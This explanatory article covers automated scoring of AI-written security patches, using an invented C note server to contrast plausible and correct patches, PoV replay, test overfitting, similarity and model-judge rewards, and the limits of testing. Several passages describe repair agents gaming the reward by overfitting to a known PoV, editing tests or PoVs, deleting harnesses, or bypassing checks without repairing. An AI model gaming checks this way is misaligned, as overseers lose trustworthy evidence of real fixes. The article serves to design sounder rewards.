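# Rewarding security patches automatically: patch correctness and test-suite overfitting

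## What a security patch is and how it is tested

A security patch is a change to a program's source code that removes a vulnerability. *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines a vulnerability as a flaw, glitch or weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. Programmers have long written these patches by hand, and AI systems built on large language models now write them too. A computer can score a patch automatically by rebuilding the program, repeating the attack that used to work, and running the project's own tests. AI developers use these scores to compare repair systems and as a reward when training new ones. Both uses depend on how often a patch that passes has actually repaired the flaw.

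### A flaw and the input that triggers it

Take an invented server that receives short notes. The first byte of each message gives the length of the note, and the note's characters follow. The server copies the note out of the message and sends it back as confirmation. Its protocol requires it to refuse malformed messages. A function in the language C does the copying:

```c
/* msg[0] is the length of the note; the note starts at msg[1].
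   msg_size is the number of bytes that arrived, at least 1.
   out has room for 255 bytes. */
int read_note(const unsigned char *msg, size_t msg_size, char *out)
{
    size_t n = msg[0];
    memcpy(out, msg + 1, n);
    return n;
}
```

An honest client with the note "abc" sends four bytes, the number 3 followed by the three letters. A dishonest one can send the number 200 with the same three letters. The function then copies 200 bytes, which include the three letters and the next 197 bytes in the computer's memory, perhaps part of another user's note or a password. The server sends all of it back. Programmers call this a buffer over-read. A buffer is a block of memory that holds a piece of data. MITRE's *CWE-130*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers length fields that don't match the data they describe. One real case it lists is Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL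 encryption library that let attackers read server memory, possibly including private keys.

The four-byte message is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input or script that triggers a flaw when someone runs the program on it. Many researchers call this a "proof of concept". PoVs vary in form. Le, Shi and Xing collected 112 historical bugs for *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026). Most of their PoVs for C and C++ projects are raw input files, while those for Go and Rust projects are short programs that call the faulty code.

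Many PoVs come from fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on many generated inputs and keeps those that make it fail. A fuzzer would find the flaw in `read_note` almost at once, since most random first bytes exceed the true length of a short message. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes open-source projects continuously. Meta (2025) describes a dataset drawn from OSS-Fuzz in its announcement of AutoPatchBench, a benchmark for AI repair. The dataset has over 5,000 reproducible vulnerabilities from more than 250 projects, and each vulnerability comes with a triggering input and the developer's fix.

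An over-read often causes no visible failure. The server copies the stray bytes, answers and carries on, so a script that only watched for crashes could miss it. Testers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, instrumentation that stops the program and reports when it makes an illegal operation such as reading outside a buffer. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the manual of a widely used one, gives the typical cost as a twofold slowdown and describes the tool as free of false alarms. On the four-byte PoV it would print something like this, here shortened:

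```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow
READ of size 200 at 0x602000000014
    #0 in memcpy
    #1 in read_note       note.c:7
    #2 in handle_message  server.c:41
    #3 in main            server.c:88
0x602000000014 is located 0 bytes after 4-byte region
```

The numbered lines are the crash stack, the chain of function calls in progress when the program failed, with the most recent call at the top. `main` had called `handle_message`, which had called `read_note`, which had called the library function `memcpy`. The last line shows that the illegal read began where the four-byte message ended. The sanitizer also makes the program exit with an error code, so another program can detect the failure without parsing the text.

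A crash stack shows where a program failed, but the mistake may be somewhere else. In the example, the root cause is one line above the failing copy, where `read_note` should compare the length byte with the size of the message but doesn't. In a large project, the faulty code may have finished long before the crash, so that it is no longer on the stack. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that roughly 60% of fixes changed a function on the crash stack. For the rest, whoever repairs the program has to look beyond those functions.

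### The patch and the project's own tests

One added line before the copy repairs the note server:

```c
    if (n > msg_size - 1) return -1;
```

The expression `msg_size - 1` is the number of note bytes that arrived. For the PoV, it is 3 and `n` is 200, so the function returns an error and copies nothing. It does the same for any other overstated length, but still accepts notes of up to 255 characters whose stated length is correct. MITRE recommends essentially the same check of the stated length against the data for this whole class of weakness.

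A patch also has to leave the rest of the program working. Most projects keep tests that run the program on known inputs and compare its behaviour with what the developers expect. The tests that existed before a fix are regression tests, and developers rerun them after every change to check that nothing has broken. Suppose the note server has three, which check that "hello" comes back as "hello", a one-letter note comes back as that letter, and an empty note gets an empty reply. All three pass both with and without the new line. Regression tests usually don't exercise the flaw being fixed, because a test that did would probably have exposed it earlier.

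The standard automatic test of a patch, called the "basic check" from here on, requires that the program builds, the known PoV no longer works, and the regression tests pass. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three steps for its repair system. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and found that most leading tools judge patches by running test suites.

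### Plausible patches and correct patches

A plausible patch is one that passes the check used to accept it. A correct patch removes the flaw for all inputs and keeps the intended behaviour. The length comparison above is both. But imagine a repairer who looks at the PoV, notices the suspiciously large number in its first byte, and writes this line instead:

```c
    if (n > 100) return -1;
```

The program builds, and the regression tests pass because their notes have at most five letters. The PoV sends the number 200, which is above the cap, so the function returns early and the sanitizer reports no error. The cap at 100 is therefore plausible, but it is wrong in two ways. A message with the number 50 and a three-letter note still makes the server send back 47 bytes of memory that it should not. A client that sends a correct number with a 150-letter note now gets an error. The basic check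 would have exposed the mistake if it had included another PoV with a number below the cap, or a regression test with a note of more than 100 letters.

Security repair is especially open to this. In *SoK*, a review of 64 repair tools, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that repair of ordinary bugs often starts from a set of passing and failing tests that developers wrote, whereas vulnerability repair often starts from one attack input. One input gives very little information about where the boundary between good and bad messages should lie. (Hu, Li and colleagues also use "plausible" a little more narrowly, for a patch that has passed security validation.)

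Correctness also depends on what the program's developers intend. If the protocol had required the server to keep whatever letters arrived and ignore a false length, the length comparison would remove the vulnerability but still be incorrect, because it would reject the message. The PoV and the three regression tests would not detect this mistake. Maintainers often record such intentions in a new test, called a developer's test, that they add with their own fix. For the note server, this test might send the number 200 with three letters and require an error in reply.

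As Meta notes, whether two versions of a program behave the same on every input is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in all cases. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit, so their system aims for plausible patches and considers correctness where it can. The gap between plausible and correct patches is large in practice. Yu and colleagues found that over 40% of the patches that passed the basic check failed the developers' tests.

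### How an AI agent repairs a program

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, edit them and run commands. The results return to the model as new input. In the typical set-up that Le and colleagues describe, a repair agent starts with a description of the bug and a copy of the unpatched project. It may also get the PoV and instructions for building and testing the code.

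The agent then works in a loop. On the note server, it would read the sanitizer report, open `note.c` near line 7, edit the function, rebuild the program and run the PoV again. If the compiler rejects the edit or the sanitizer stops the program again, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again. Kumushi, the agent that Wang and colleagues built, outputs a patch only once the program builds, the PoV no longer triggers the sanitizer and the test suite passes.

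Patch generators produce more passing patches when they can retry. In April 2025, Meta published a deliberately simple generator with its benchmark. It rewrote one function at a time, allowed up to ten retries, and tested only whether the program built and the crash had gone. With Llama 4 Maverick, it produced 73 patches that passed both checks, 44 of them on the first attempt, and the total kept growing up to the tenth. The models are now old, but the basic loop of generating, testing and retrying has stayed the same.

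An agent that cannot build the project cannot use the loop. When Le and colleagues added build and test instructions to the prompt, the rate at which patches stopped the PoV rose by about 20% on C and C++ projects, which each have their own way of building. The gain was much smaller in Go and Rust, where the build system is uniform and an agent can work it out for itself.

In many of these setups, the agent can repeatedly run the same PoV that will later be used to judge its patch. It can stop editing once that input no longer triggers the vulnerability and the tests pass, regardless of how the patched program handles other inputs.

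### Scoring attempts automatically

The result of the check can be used to train the model as well as guide it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a numerical score called a reward, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual procedure when the reward is automatically checked. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and a verifier program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failures less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the note server and three pass, two with the length comparison and one with the cap at 100. All three receive a 1, so training reinforces them equally.

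Meta suggested using its patch-testing tools for this purpose, and Le and colleagues report that developers increasingly train models on recorded attempts that pass a benchmark.

A checking program is attractive because it takes very little computing power to run and returns the same score every time. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, contrasts such a program with a learned reward model, a second neural network that predicts how people would rate an answer. The network needs computing power for each score, and its ratings are approximations with flaws that the model being trained can exploit.

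Unstable scores are a separate problem. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training a language model to write PoVs for known flaws, a task related to patching. A language model acting as judge gave different verdicts on the same PoV from one run to the next, which made it useless as a reward. The developers instead use simple text comparison to match the error type and crash location from the sanitizer report.

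Human review is the older alternative, and probably the better one for a single patch. An expert works out the root cause from the crash report and judges whether the patch fixes it. Wang and colleagues consider these judgments usually reliable, but too laborious for the number of vulnerabilities awaiting repair. Yu and colleagues surveyed earlier projects and found that those that manually reviewed patches for many kinds of flaw typically examined only a sample because of the effort involved, and that none published the criteria its reviewers had applied. Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing one incoming vulnerability report takes hours to days. Reviewing a patch is a different job, but it requires much of the same understanding.

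Training requires scoring many patches. A modest run with eight attempts at each of 1,000 flaws produces 8,000 patches in a single pass. At an hour per patch, one reviewer would need about four working years to score them. Computers can build and test them in parallel.

Patches cannot always be scored by running them. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reward design, reports that reliable signals from running code are often weak or missing for vulnerabilities, and that several projects instead measure how closely a patch resembles the developer's fix. This score is also repeatable and easy to compute, but Yu and colleagues point out that one wrong variable name can make a patch useless while hardly affecting its similarity score. On the note server, the score would barely separate the cap at 100 from the correct length comparison, because the two share most of their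 characters.

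## How a patch is turned into a reward

The simplest reward for a patch turns the basic check into a product of three factors, each of them 0 or 1:

R = build × PoV blocked × tests passed

One failure makes the product 0. For example, a patch with a missing semicolon earns 0 because the program doesn't build. The middle factor is the hardest to compute correctly, because the scoring program has to show that something no longer happens.

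### Running the check

In pseudocode, the computation looks like this:

```
reward(project, patch, pov, old_tests, repeats):
    copy = fresh copy of the vulnerable project
    apply patch to copy, program source only
    if copy does not build: return 0

    do this `repeats` times:
        outcome = run pov on copy
        if outcome is not BLOCKED: return 0

    for each test in old_tests:
        if test fails on copy: return 0

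    return 1
```

The patch may change only the program's own source, since an agent that could edit the PoV or the tests could pass without repairing anything. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system in which one agent attacks a program and another patches it. The system saves a copy of the PoV files before each call to the patching agent and afterwards undoes any change the agent made to them.

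The PoV runs more than once because some flaws appear only some of the time, such as when two threads race to use the same memory. Suppose a PoV triggers its flaw on 30% of runs of the unpatched program. A patch that does nothing would then pass a single run 70% of the time, ten runs about 3% of the time, and thirteen runs less than 1% of the time. If the PoV triggers with probability p, a useless patch passes k runs with probability (1 − p)^k, so the scorer can estimate p on the unpatched program and choose k accordingly. Repetition helps less against a patch that makes the flaw rarer without removing it. If the patch lowers p to 1%, it still has an 88% chance of passing thirteen runs.

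The list `old_tests` holds the tests that passed on the unpatched program, because a test that already failed gives no information about the patch. It should also leave out flaky tests, which pass or fail at random. For its ordinary coding tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* ran the tests with and without the reference patch and required the results to stay the same over eight reruns. Iranmanesh and colleagues also check at scoring time. When a test fails after patching, they compare with a fresh run on the unpatched program before blaming the patch. The patch may not be at fault if, for example, the project's test runner found the newly added PoV files and ran them as tests.

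The order of the steps doesn't affect the product. Replaying the PoV first usually saves time, since a full test suite can be slow and doesn't need to run if the patch fails to stop the PoV.

*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses a reward of this form for ordinary bugs. A model repairs its own failed solutions to programming-contest problems. It earns 1 if the repaired program passes both the test it had failed and every test the old version passed, and 0 otherwise. The previously passed tests include some that the model never sees. The failed test takes the place of the PoV but is more demanding, because the repaired program must give the same output as a reference solution, whereas a PoV for the note server requires only that the over-read stop.

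### Three outcomes of a PoV run

Suppose a patch accidentally adds an endless loop to `read_note`, just before the copy, that starts only when the length byte is above 100. The program builds, and the regression tests pass because their notes are short. When the PoV arrives, the server hangs, and the scoring program times out after a minute. The sanitizer reports nothing because the illegal read never happens. A scorer that checked only for a sanitizer report would give this patch a 1, although anyone can now freeze the server with one message.

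Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore record one of three outcomes for every PoV run:

- **Reproduced:** the PoV ran and the vulnerable behaviour occurred.
- **Blocked:** the PoV ran and the vulnerable behaviour did not occur.
- **Inconclusive:** the run established neither, for example because of a timeout, a failed build or a missing harness (the small program that feeds the PoV to the code under test).

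Only a "blocked" result counts in a patch's favour. If inconclusive runs counted as blocked, an agent could earn the reward by deleting the test harness. If they counted as reproduced, every failure of the test setup would look like an unfixed vulnerability.

The distinction matters even more for flaws that don't crash the program. A path-traversal flaw, for example, lets an attacker make a program write a file outside its intended folder. The sanitizer doesn't detect this, so the PoV itself has to check for the misplaced file. If the PoV script fails before it reaches the program, no file appears, and the result looks the same as a successful repair.

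Giving 0 for an inconclusive run, as the pseudocode does, prevents false passes but sometimes penalises a good patch for a fault in the test machine. A scorer can reduce these errors by running the same PoV on the unpatched program in the same environment. If the flaw reproduces there, the patch probably caused the inconclusive result and should get 0. If that run is also inconclusive, the attempt is better left out of training.

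Inconclusive runs can also distort an average. When Iranmanesh and colleagues score finished patches against several PoVs, they divide the number blocked by the number of conclusive runs and report the inconclusive ones separately. That is reasonable for an evaluation that people read, but it would make a poor reward, because a patch that hung on four of five PoVs and blocked the other would get a perfect score.

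### The two-sided test

A PoV can also stop working for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as a service on the test machine that has shut down. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes BugStone-E2E, a system that searches programs for flaws similar to ones developers have fixed before, writes PoVs for them, and then proposes patches. To guard against unrelated failures, it uses a two-sided test in which the PoV must work on the original program, fail once the patch is in place, and work again after the system removes the patch. If the PoV still fails after the patch is removed, something other than the patch stopped it.

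Wu and colleagues say that the last step keeps a broken build or environment from passing as a fix. This is true only of damage that remains after the patch is removed. If the patch itself breaks the build, removing it repairs the build, the PoV works again, and the sequence of results is the same as for a good patch. The endless loop in the previous example would also pass. The two-sided test therefore still needs a separate build check and an "inconclusive" outcome.

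The researchers tried the test on 23 findings with working PoVs. BugStone-E2E produced a patch for each, and all 23 passed. The patches changed a median of eight lines, and 21 of them touched a single file. But only 11 of the findings came from an independent project, OpenAI's Python SDK. The other 12 came from two exercises: an internal web application and a C++ program for practising vulnerability hunting. The agent also recorded the results itself, and the researchers did not rerun the tests. Their summary of the system's main scans lists no runtime evidence for any finding in the SDK, which is hard to reconcile with 11 working PoVs there.

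Wu and colleagues call the patching stage a prototype. They say the test establishes that a patch blocks the demonstrated PoV and that removing the patch restores the flaw, but not that the repair is complete, that it breaks nothing else, or that maintainers would accept it.

### Partial credit

An all-or-nothing reward is easy to interpret, but on hard tasks it often gives the model nothing to learn from. A common training method compares each attempt with the others on the same task by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. In the earlier example, three of eight attempts at the note server passed, so the average was 0.375. Each passing attempt gets a weight of about +1.3 and each failing one about −0.8. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model doesn't change. The MiMo-V2.6 team discards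 groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

Partial credit is meant to fill this gap. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, CodeRL, a system for writing programs, used graded penalties, and others added points for structural similarity to a known solution. But the points can reward the wrong kind of progress. A scheme for the note server might give 0.2 for building, 0.5 for blocking the PoV, and up to 0.3 for the share of old tests passed. The unpatched program would score 0.5. A patch that makes the server refuse every message fails all three tests but blocks the PoV, so it would score 0.7, compared with 0 under the product. If no attempt in the group finds the real repair, training with partial credit pushes the model towards refusing every message.

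A safer variant leaves failures at 0 and distinguishes only among the patches that pass. The survey describes Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code works. The MiMo-V2.6 team similarly compares passing solutions to the same task and favours the more accurate and efficient ones. The variant doesn't help with groups in which every patch fails. It could separate the patch with the length comparison from the one with the cap at 100, if the grader can identify the better one.

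### Similarity to the human fix

Rewards based on similarity to the developer's fix don't run the program at all, so they require only the two pieces of code.

*LLM-Powered Code Vulnerability Repair with Reinforcement Learning and Semantic Reward* (Islam, Khoury and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, SecRepair, which generates fixed code and a comment explaining the vulnerability. The abstract links its "semantic reward", a score for closeness in meaning, to generating the comments, so it is unclear how much the reward influenced the patches.

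Three of the same researchers applied the idea directly to code in a second system, SecureCode. Their paper, *Code Security Vulnerability Repair Using Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Islam, Bahrami Karkevandi and Najafirad, 2024), starts from a weakness of ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the human fix piece by piece. A security fix often adds only one or two lines to a function, so a model that copies the vulnerable function unchanged still matches almost all of the corrected version, and training does little to teach it the missing lines. SecureCode's reward scores the repaired lines with CodeBLEU, which combines matching text with matching program structure. A second score, BERTScore, uses a neural network to compare the meaning of code and is intended to preserve what the function does.

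SeCuRepair, a later system, combines four comparisons. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, give a practical reason for not running the patches, which is that large collections of real vulnerabilities lack the build environments and tests this would require. They also reject plain text similarity, because it penalises a valid patch that happens to be written differently. Their reward is the average of these four scores:

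- the overlap in short sequences of words and symbols (BLEU)
- the overlap between syntax trees, which represent the grammatical structure of the code
- the overlap in data flow, meaning which values depend on which others
- the similarity of control flow, meaning the possible orders in which statements can run

Code that can't be parsed earns 0.

The note server shows how such scores err. The human fix is the first line below, the wrong cap is the second, and the third is a correct repair in different words:

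```c
    if (n > msg_size - 1) return -1;   /* human fix */
    if (n > 100) return -1;            /* wrong */
    if (msg_size <= n) return -1;      /* correct */
```

BLEU counts matching sequences of various lengths. Seven of the nine pairs of neighbouring symbols in the wrong line also occur in the human fix, but only five of the nine in the correct line do, so the wrong patch scores higher. SeCuRepair's data-flow score should favour the correct patch, since the cap never uses `msg_size`, but it is one of four components. The syntax and data-flow scores both measure what share of the human fix appears in the patch, so extra code doesn't lower them. A patch that contained the right check and also introduced a new flaw could keep full marks on both.

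Yang and colleagues report that SeCuRepair improved on the best earlier systems by 34–37% in CodeBLEU, but this gain is hard to interpret because CodeBLEU largely consists of the same comparisons as the reward. Their human study is better evidence, although people reading a patch can miss problems that running it would reveal.

### A model's judgement

Another way to avoid running the program is to use a second language model to judge whether the patch works. In *Vul-R2* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a critic model judges whether the patch repairs the vulnerability. The reward is −2 if the critic rejects the patch, and 1 plus a similarity score between 0 and 1 if the critic accepts it. The answer also gains or loses a point depending on whether it follows the required format.

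Wen and colleagues chose a critic model because a vulnerability often has several correct repairs, and a model can disregard differences in comments, spacing and variable names. But a wrong patch that the critic accepts earns at least three points more than a correct patch that it rejects. In Vul-R2, the critic is the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from which the researchers trained the repair model, so there is little reason to expect it to catch mistakes that the repair model can't.

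The critic's measured benefit was small. Vul-R2 repaired 108 of the 435 vulnerabilities in one test set with the critic and 101 without it. On a second test set, it repaired 144 with the critic and 143 without it. A repair counted only if one of up to ten attempts matched the human fix symbol for symbol, so these results can't show whether the critic correctly judged patches that differ from the human fix, which is where it was supposed to help.

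Other evidence suggests that such judgements are unreliable. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that even leading models struggled to tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) tested a model judge on ordinary bug-fixing tasks. The judge had to predict whether the reference patch would pass a new test and a known wrong patch would fail it. When the researchers ran the tests, they found that 30 of the judge's 61 positive verdicts were wrong. Judging a test differs from judging a patch, but both require predicting what code will do without running it.

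### Which systems learned from running patches

SecureCode, SeCuRepair and Vul-R2, all built for vulnerability repair, compute their rewards without running the patched program. *SYNTHFIX*, another repair system, takes its training feedback from syntax trees, control flow and ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code without executing it. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026), whose dataset includes repair tasks, gets its rewards from a teacher model.

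Rewards from running code are common for ordinary bugs. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* lists SWE-Gym, DeepSWE and Repair-R1 among the systems that use them. They are less common for security flaws, largely because of the available data. Vul-R2's training set, for example, consists of functions taken from past security fixes, and a function on its own usually can't be built or attacked. Datasets that include a PoV for each flaw, like the OSS-Fuzz dataset described earlier, remove much of this obstacle.

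P2PATCH and BugStone-E2E, both from 2026, replay PoVs to guide existing models in writing patches and to decide which patches to accept. Neither uses the results to train a model.

### Rewarding the discovery of a flaw

MiMo-V2.6, which Xiaomi described in October 2026, learned from running proofs of vulnerability (PoVs), but its task was to write a PoV for a known flaw, not to patch the flaw. OSS-Fuzz supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases.

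A crash alone isn't enough to earn the reward, because a complex C or C++ project may have dozens of places where an input can crash it. One established solution, which the CyberGym benchmark uses, is to accept a PoV if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. The MiMo-V2.6 team rejected this method because a correct PoV may crash both versions and fail the test if the developer's patch is incomplete, and because unrelated differences between the versions can change the verdict.

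Matching the error type and crash location against the sanitizer report avoids both problems. The location is the topmost project function on the crash stack. For the note server, a PoV would have to produce a `heap-buffer-overflow` in `read_note`. The entry above it, `memcpy`, doesn't count because it is a library function. The task description comes from the same report, so it gives the model the error type and function that the scorer checks. Matching still wrongly rejects an input that triggers the same bug but crashes in another function, and wrongly accepts an input that triggers a different bug with the same error type in the same function.

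A patch scorer should treat any sanitizer report during the replay as a failure, wherever it occurs, rather than apply this rule in reverse. Suppose a patched `read_note` correctly returns −1, but `handle_message` treats that −1 as the length of the reply and crashes while trying to send an enormous note. A scorer that checked only for the original report would count the PoV as blocked, because the new crash is in a different function.

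## Why passing tests is weaker evidence than a working exploit

A reward for a PoV supports a much stronger conclusion than a reward for a patch, even when both come from the same program, sanitizer and input. If the four-byte message makes the note server read past the message's end, the server has a flaw, and anyone can confirm this by resending the message. A patched server that rejects the message has been shown to handle only that one input correctly.

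### One input and every input

Call the original program P and the patched one P′. A PoV establishes one statement:

- There is an input on which P fails.

Someone who calls the patch correct makes two others:

- There is no input on which the flaw makes P′ fail.
- On every legitimate input, P′ does what its developers intend.

One example proves an existential statement, which says that some input has a given property. A universal statement says that every input has it, so one counterexample refutes it, but examples that agree with it prove it only if they cover every case. The basic check on the note server tries four messages (the PoV and the three regression tests) out of more than 10^600 possible messages of up to 256 bytes.

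The classic version of this argument concerns a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1969) calculated that trying all 2^54 pairs of numbers, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Testers could sample only a negligible fraction and might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ...". The argument assumes that testers treat the mechanism as a black box, observing only its inputs and outputs.

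A PoV that still works after patching proves the patch wrong as firmly as it proved the original program vulnerable. Inputs that fail to trigger a flaw are weaker evidence, whether an attacker or someone testing a patch tried them, because another input might succeed. A reward of 0 for a reproduced PoV is therefore much stronger evidence that a patch is wrong than a reward of 1 is that it is right. Wang and colleagues call replay checks complete but not sound, borrowing terms from programming-language theory. A good patch passes them, but a patch that passes may leave the flaw reachable by another route through the program.

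A defender has more to do when nobody has pointed out the flaw. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 tasks in which an agent receives a project's code and a description of the threats to it, but not the type of weakness, its location or the number of places where it occurs. The agent has to find and repair every occurrence, while an attacker can succeed with one. The scoring program still runs a finite set of tests, so the researchers reviewed the tests by hand to make sure that incomplete repairs would fail.

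### What a pass is worth

A pass is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the share of correct patches that pass the basic check, divided by the share of wrong ones that pass.

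Yu and colleagues made 6,270 repair attempts on their benchmark, PVBench, and ran the developers' tests on every patch that passed the basic check. The calculation from their counts requires assuming that the patches that passed both the check and the tests are exactly the correct ones, and that the basic check rejected no correct patch.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the basic check | 1,702 | 1,250 | 2,952 |
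| Failed the basic check | 0 (assumed) | 3,318 | 3,318 |
| Total | 1,702 | 4,568 | 6,270 |

An attempt has a 27.1% chance of being correct before the check (1,702 of 6,270) and a 57.7% chance after passing it (1,702 of 2,952). We assume that every correct patch passes, and 27.4% of wrong attempts also pass. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 0.274, or about 3.7, which raises the odds that an attempt is correct from 0.37 to 1.36.

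Neither assumption is quite true. Yu and colleagues also read the 1,702 patches that passed everything and judged 172 of them incorrect because those patches got around a check without repairing the program. Counting these as wrong lowers the probability after a pass to 51.8% and the ratio to 3.3. If the basic check had also rejected one correct patch in twenty, the ratio would fall to about 3.1. Some correct patches may also have been counted as wrong, since some developers' tests compare exact error messages and would fail a sound patch that worded them differently.

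The ratio varies much more between repair systems. Under the original assumptions, it is 15 for SWE-Agent with GPT-4.1, the weakest combination in the study, and only 1.5 for PatchAgent with Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest. A patch that passed had about the same chance of being correct in both cases, 58% and 60%. But few of SWE-Agent's attempts passed, so a pass greatly raised the odds that a patch was correct. Two thirds of PatchAgent's wrong attempts passed, so a pass raised the odds much less. If a system learned to pass every time without repairing every flaw, the ratio would be 1 and a pass would be no evidence that a patch was correct.

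When automated checks can't separate good patches from bad ones, other evidence is needed. Wang and colleagues compared their agent Kumushi with OpenAI's Codex and found no statistically significant difference between the tools on the proofs of vulnerability (PoVs), the test suites or fuzzer-made variants of the PoVs. They also had experts judge the patches without knowing which tool had written them. On the 144 bugs where both tools had a plausible patch, the experts preferred Kumushi's in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and rated the two as equal in 37. If the tools were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

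### Blocking many inputs

The obvious remedy is to try more inputs. Suppose a patched program fails on a share p of the inputs that a tester draws at random. As with repeated runs of a single PoV, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three: a tester who sees no failures in n draws can be 95% confident that p is below roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of more than 30 operations. At the same confidence, a thousand inputs without a failure imply a failure rate below 0.3%, and a million imply one below 3 in a million.

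The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If the note server had a second function, for notes that begin with `#bin`, and it contained the same unchecked copy, a patch that repaired only `read_note` would leave the server open to attack. Fewer than one random message in 4 billion has a note that starts with those four characters, so a million random messages would almost certainly miss the flaw. The tester would correctly report a failure rate below 3 in a million, but an attacker who had read the source code would need only one message to exploit the flaw.

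Many fuzzers do better than random guessing because they keep the inputs that reach new code and vary them further. Their inputs are then not independent, so the rule of three doesn't strictly apply. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) instead uses a method from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed. It treats each path through the program as a species, and a path that ends in a crash as a separate one. The chance that the next input belongs to a new species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs tried. A newly discovered crash would be a new species, so this figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a new crash.

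Böhme fuzzed libjpeg-turbo, an image library, for a week. After one day and 125 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, which puts the estimated chance that the next input would cause a crash at no more than about 8 in 10 million. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had tried 973 million inputs and covered an estimated 99.7% of the paths it could reach, and it had found no crashes.

Böhme presents the method as a partial answer to Dijkstra, because a tester can now estimate the likelihood that a program has no bugs. Hamlet and Taylor, whom Böhme cites, had argued that fuzzing that finds nothing, however long it runs, justifies no confidence that a program is free of flaws. Much of this disagreement disappears once we include a condition from Böhme's footnote, that the statistics hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate from its starting files using its methods of changing them.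 An attacker can use inputs outside that set.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

FFmpeg, a video library and one of the most heavily fuzzed programs, had a flaw of this sort for 16 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how an Anthropic model found it. FFmpeg's decoder divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to, where 65,535 means that the block belongs to no slice. But the decoder also numbers the slices without an upper limit, so in a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them gets that number. The decoder then treats a block that doesn't exist as part of that slice and writes outside its memory. Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that makes random changes to them is very unlikely to produce 65,536, but an attacker can build such a frame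 deliberately.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run a faulty line of code five million times without catching the bug. If those runs had been independent random samples, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.6 per million runs. That bound may well be accurate for the inputs the tools generated.

Carlini and colleagues believe that this flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack. SRLabs reports in *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* that attackers did exploit a flaw in libwebp, an image library that Chrome and Safari use, and that Google's large fuzzing operation, including OSS-Fuzz, had not flagged it.

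Security researchers distinguish bad luck from an opponent. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham discuss cryptographic protocols of only two to five messages in which people kept finding bugs years after publication. They compare designing one to programming a computer that gives maliciously wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", which makes random errors, the kind for which the rule of three works.

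An attacker can often study the patch. Carlini and colleagues call a published patch a roadmap to the bug, and if the patch is incomplete, the attacker can also see which inputs it fails to block. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes an experiment in which, in some rounds, the defender patches the software first and the attacker then sees the patch and the original exploit, if there was one. The attacker wins by finding an exploit that works on the patched software, and also wins if the patch has broken the program. This is a harder test than replaying a fixed list of inputs, but an attacker's failure to find an exploit doesn't prove that none exists.

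### Where an exploit proves less

Exploit checks, such as the *MiMo-V2.6* reward, can also be wrong, because they can accept an input that triggers a different bug from the intended one. But that input still proves that the program has a defect, because it made the program fail.

For memory errors, this kind of proof is very reliable. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, all of them real. If the rule of three applies, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.7% of such findings are false alarms. By comparison, 42% of the patches that passed PVBench's basic check failed the developers' tests.

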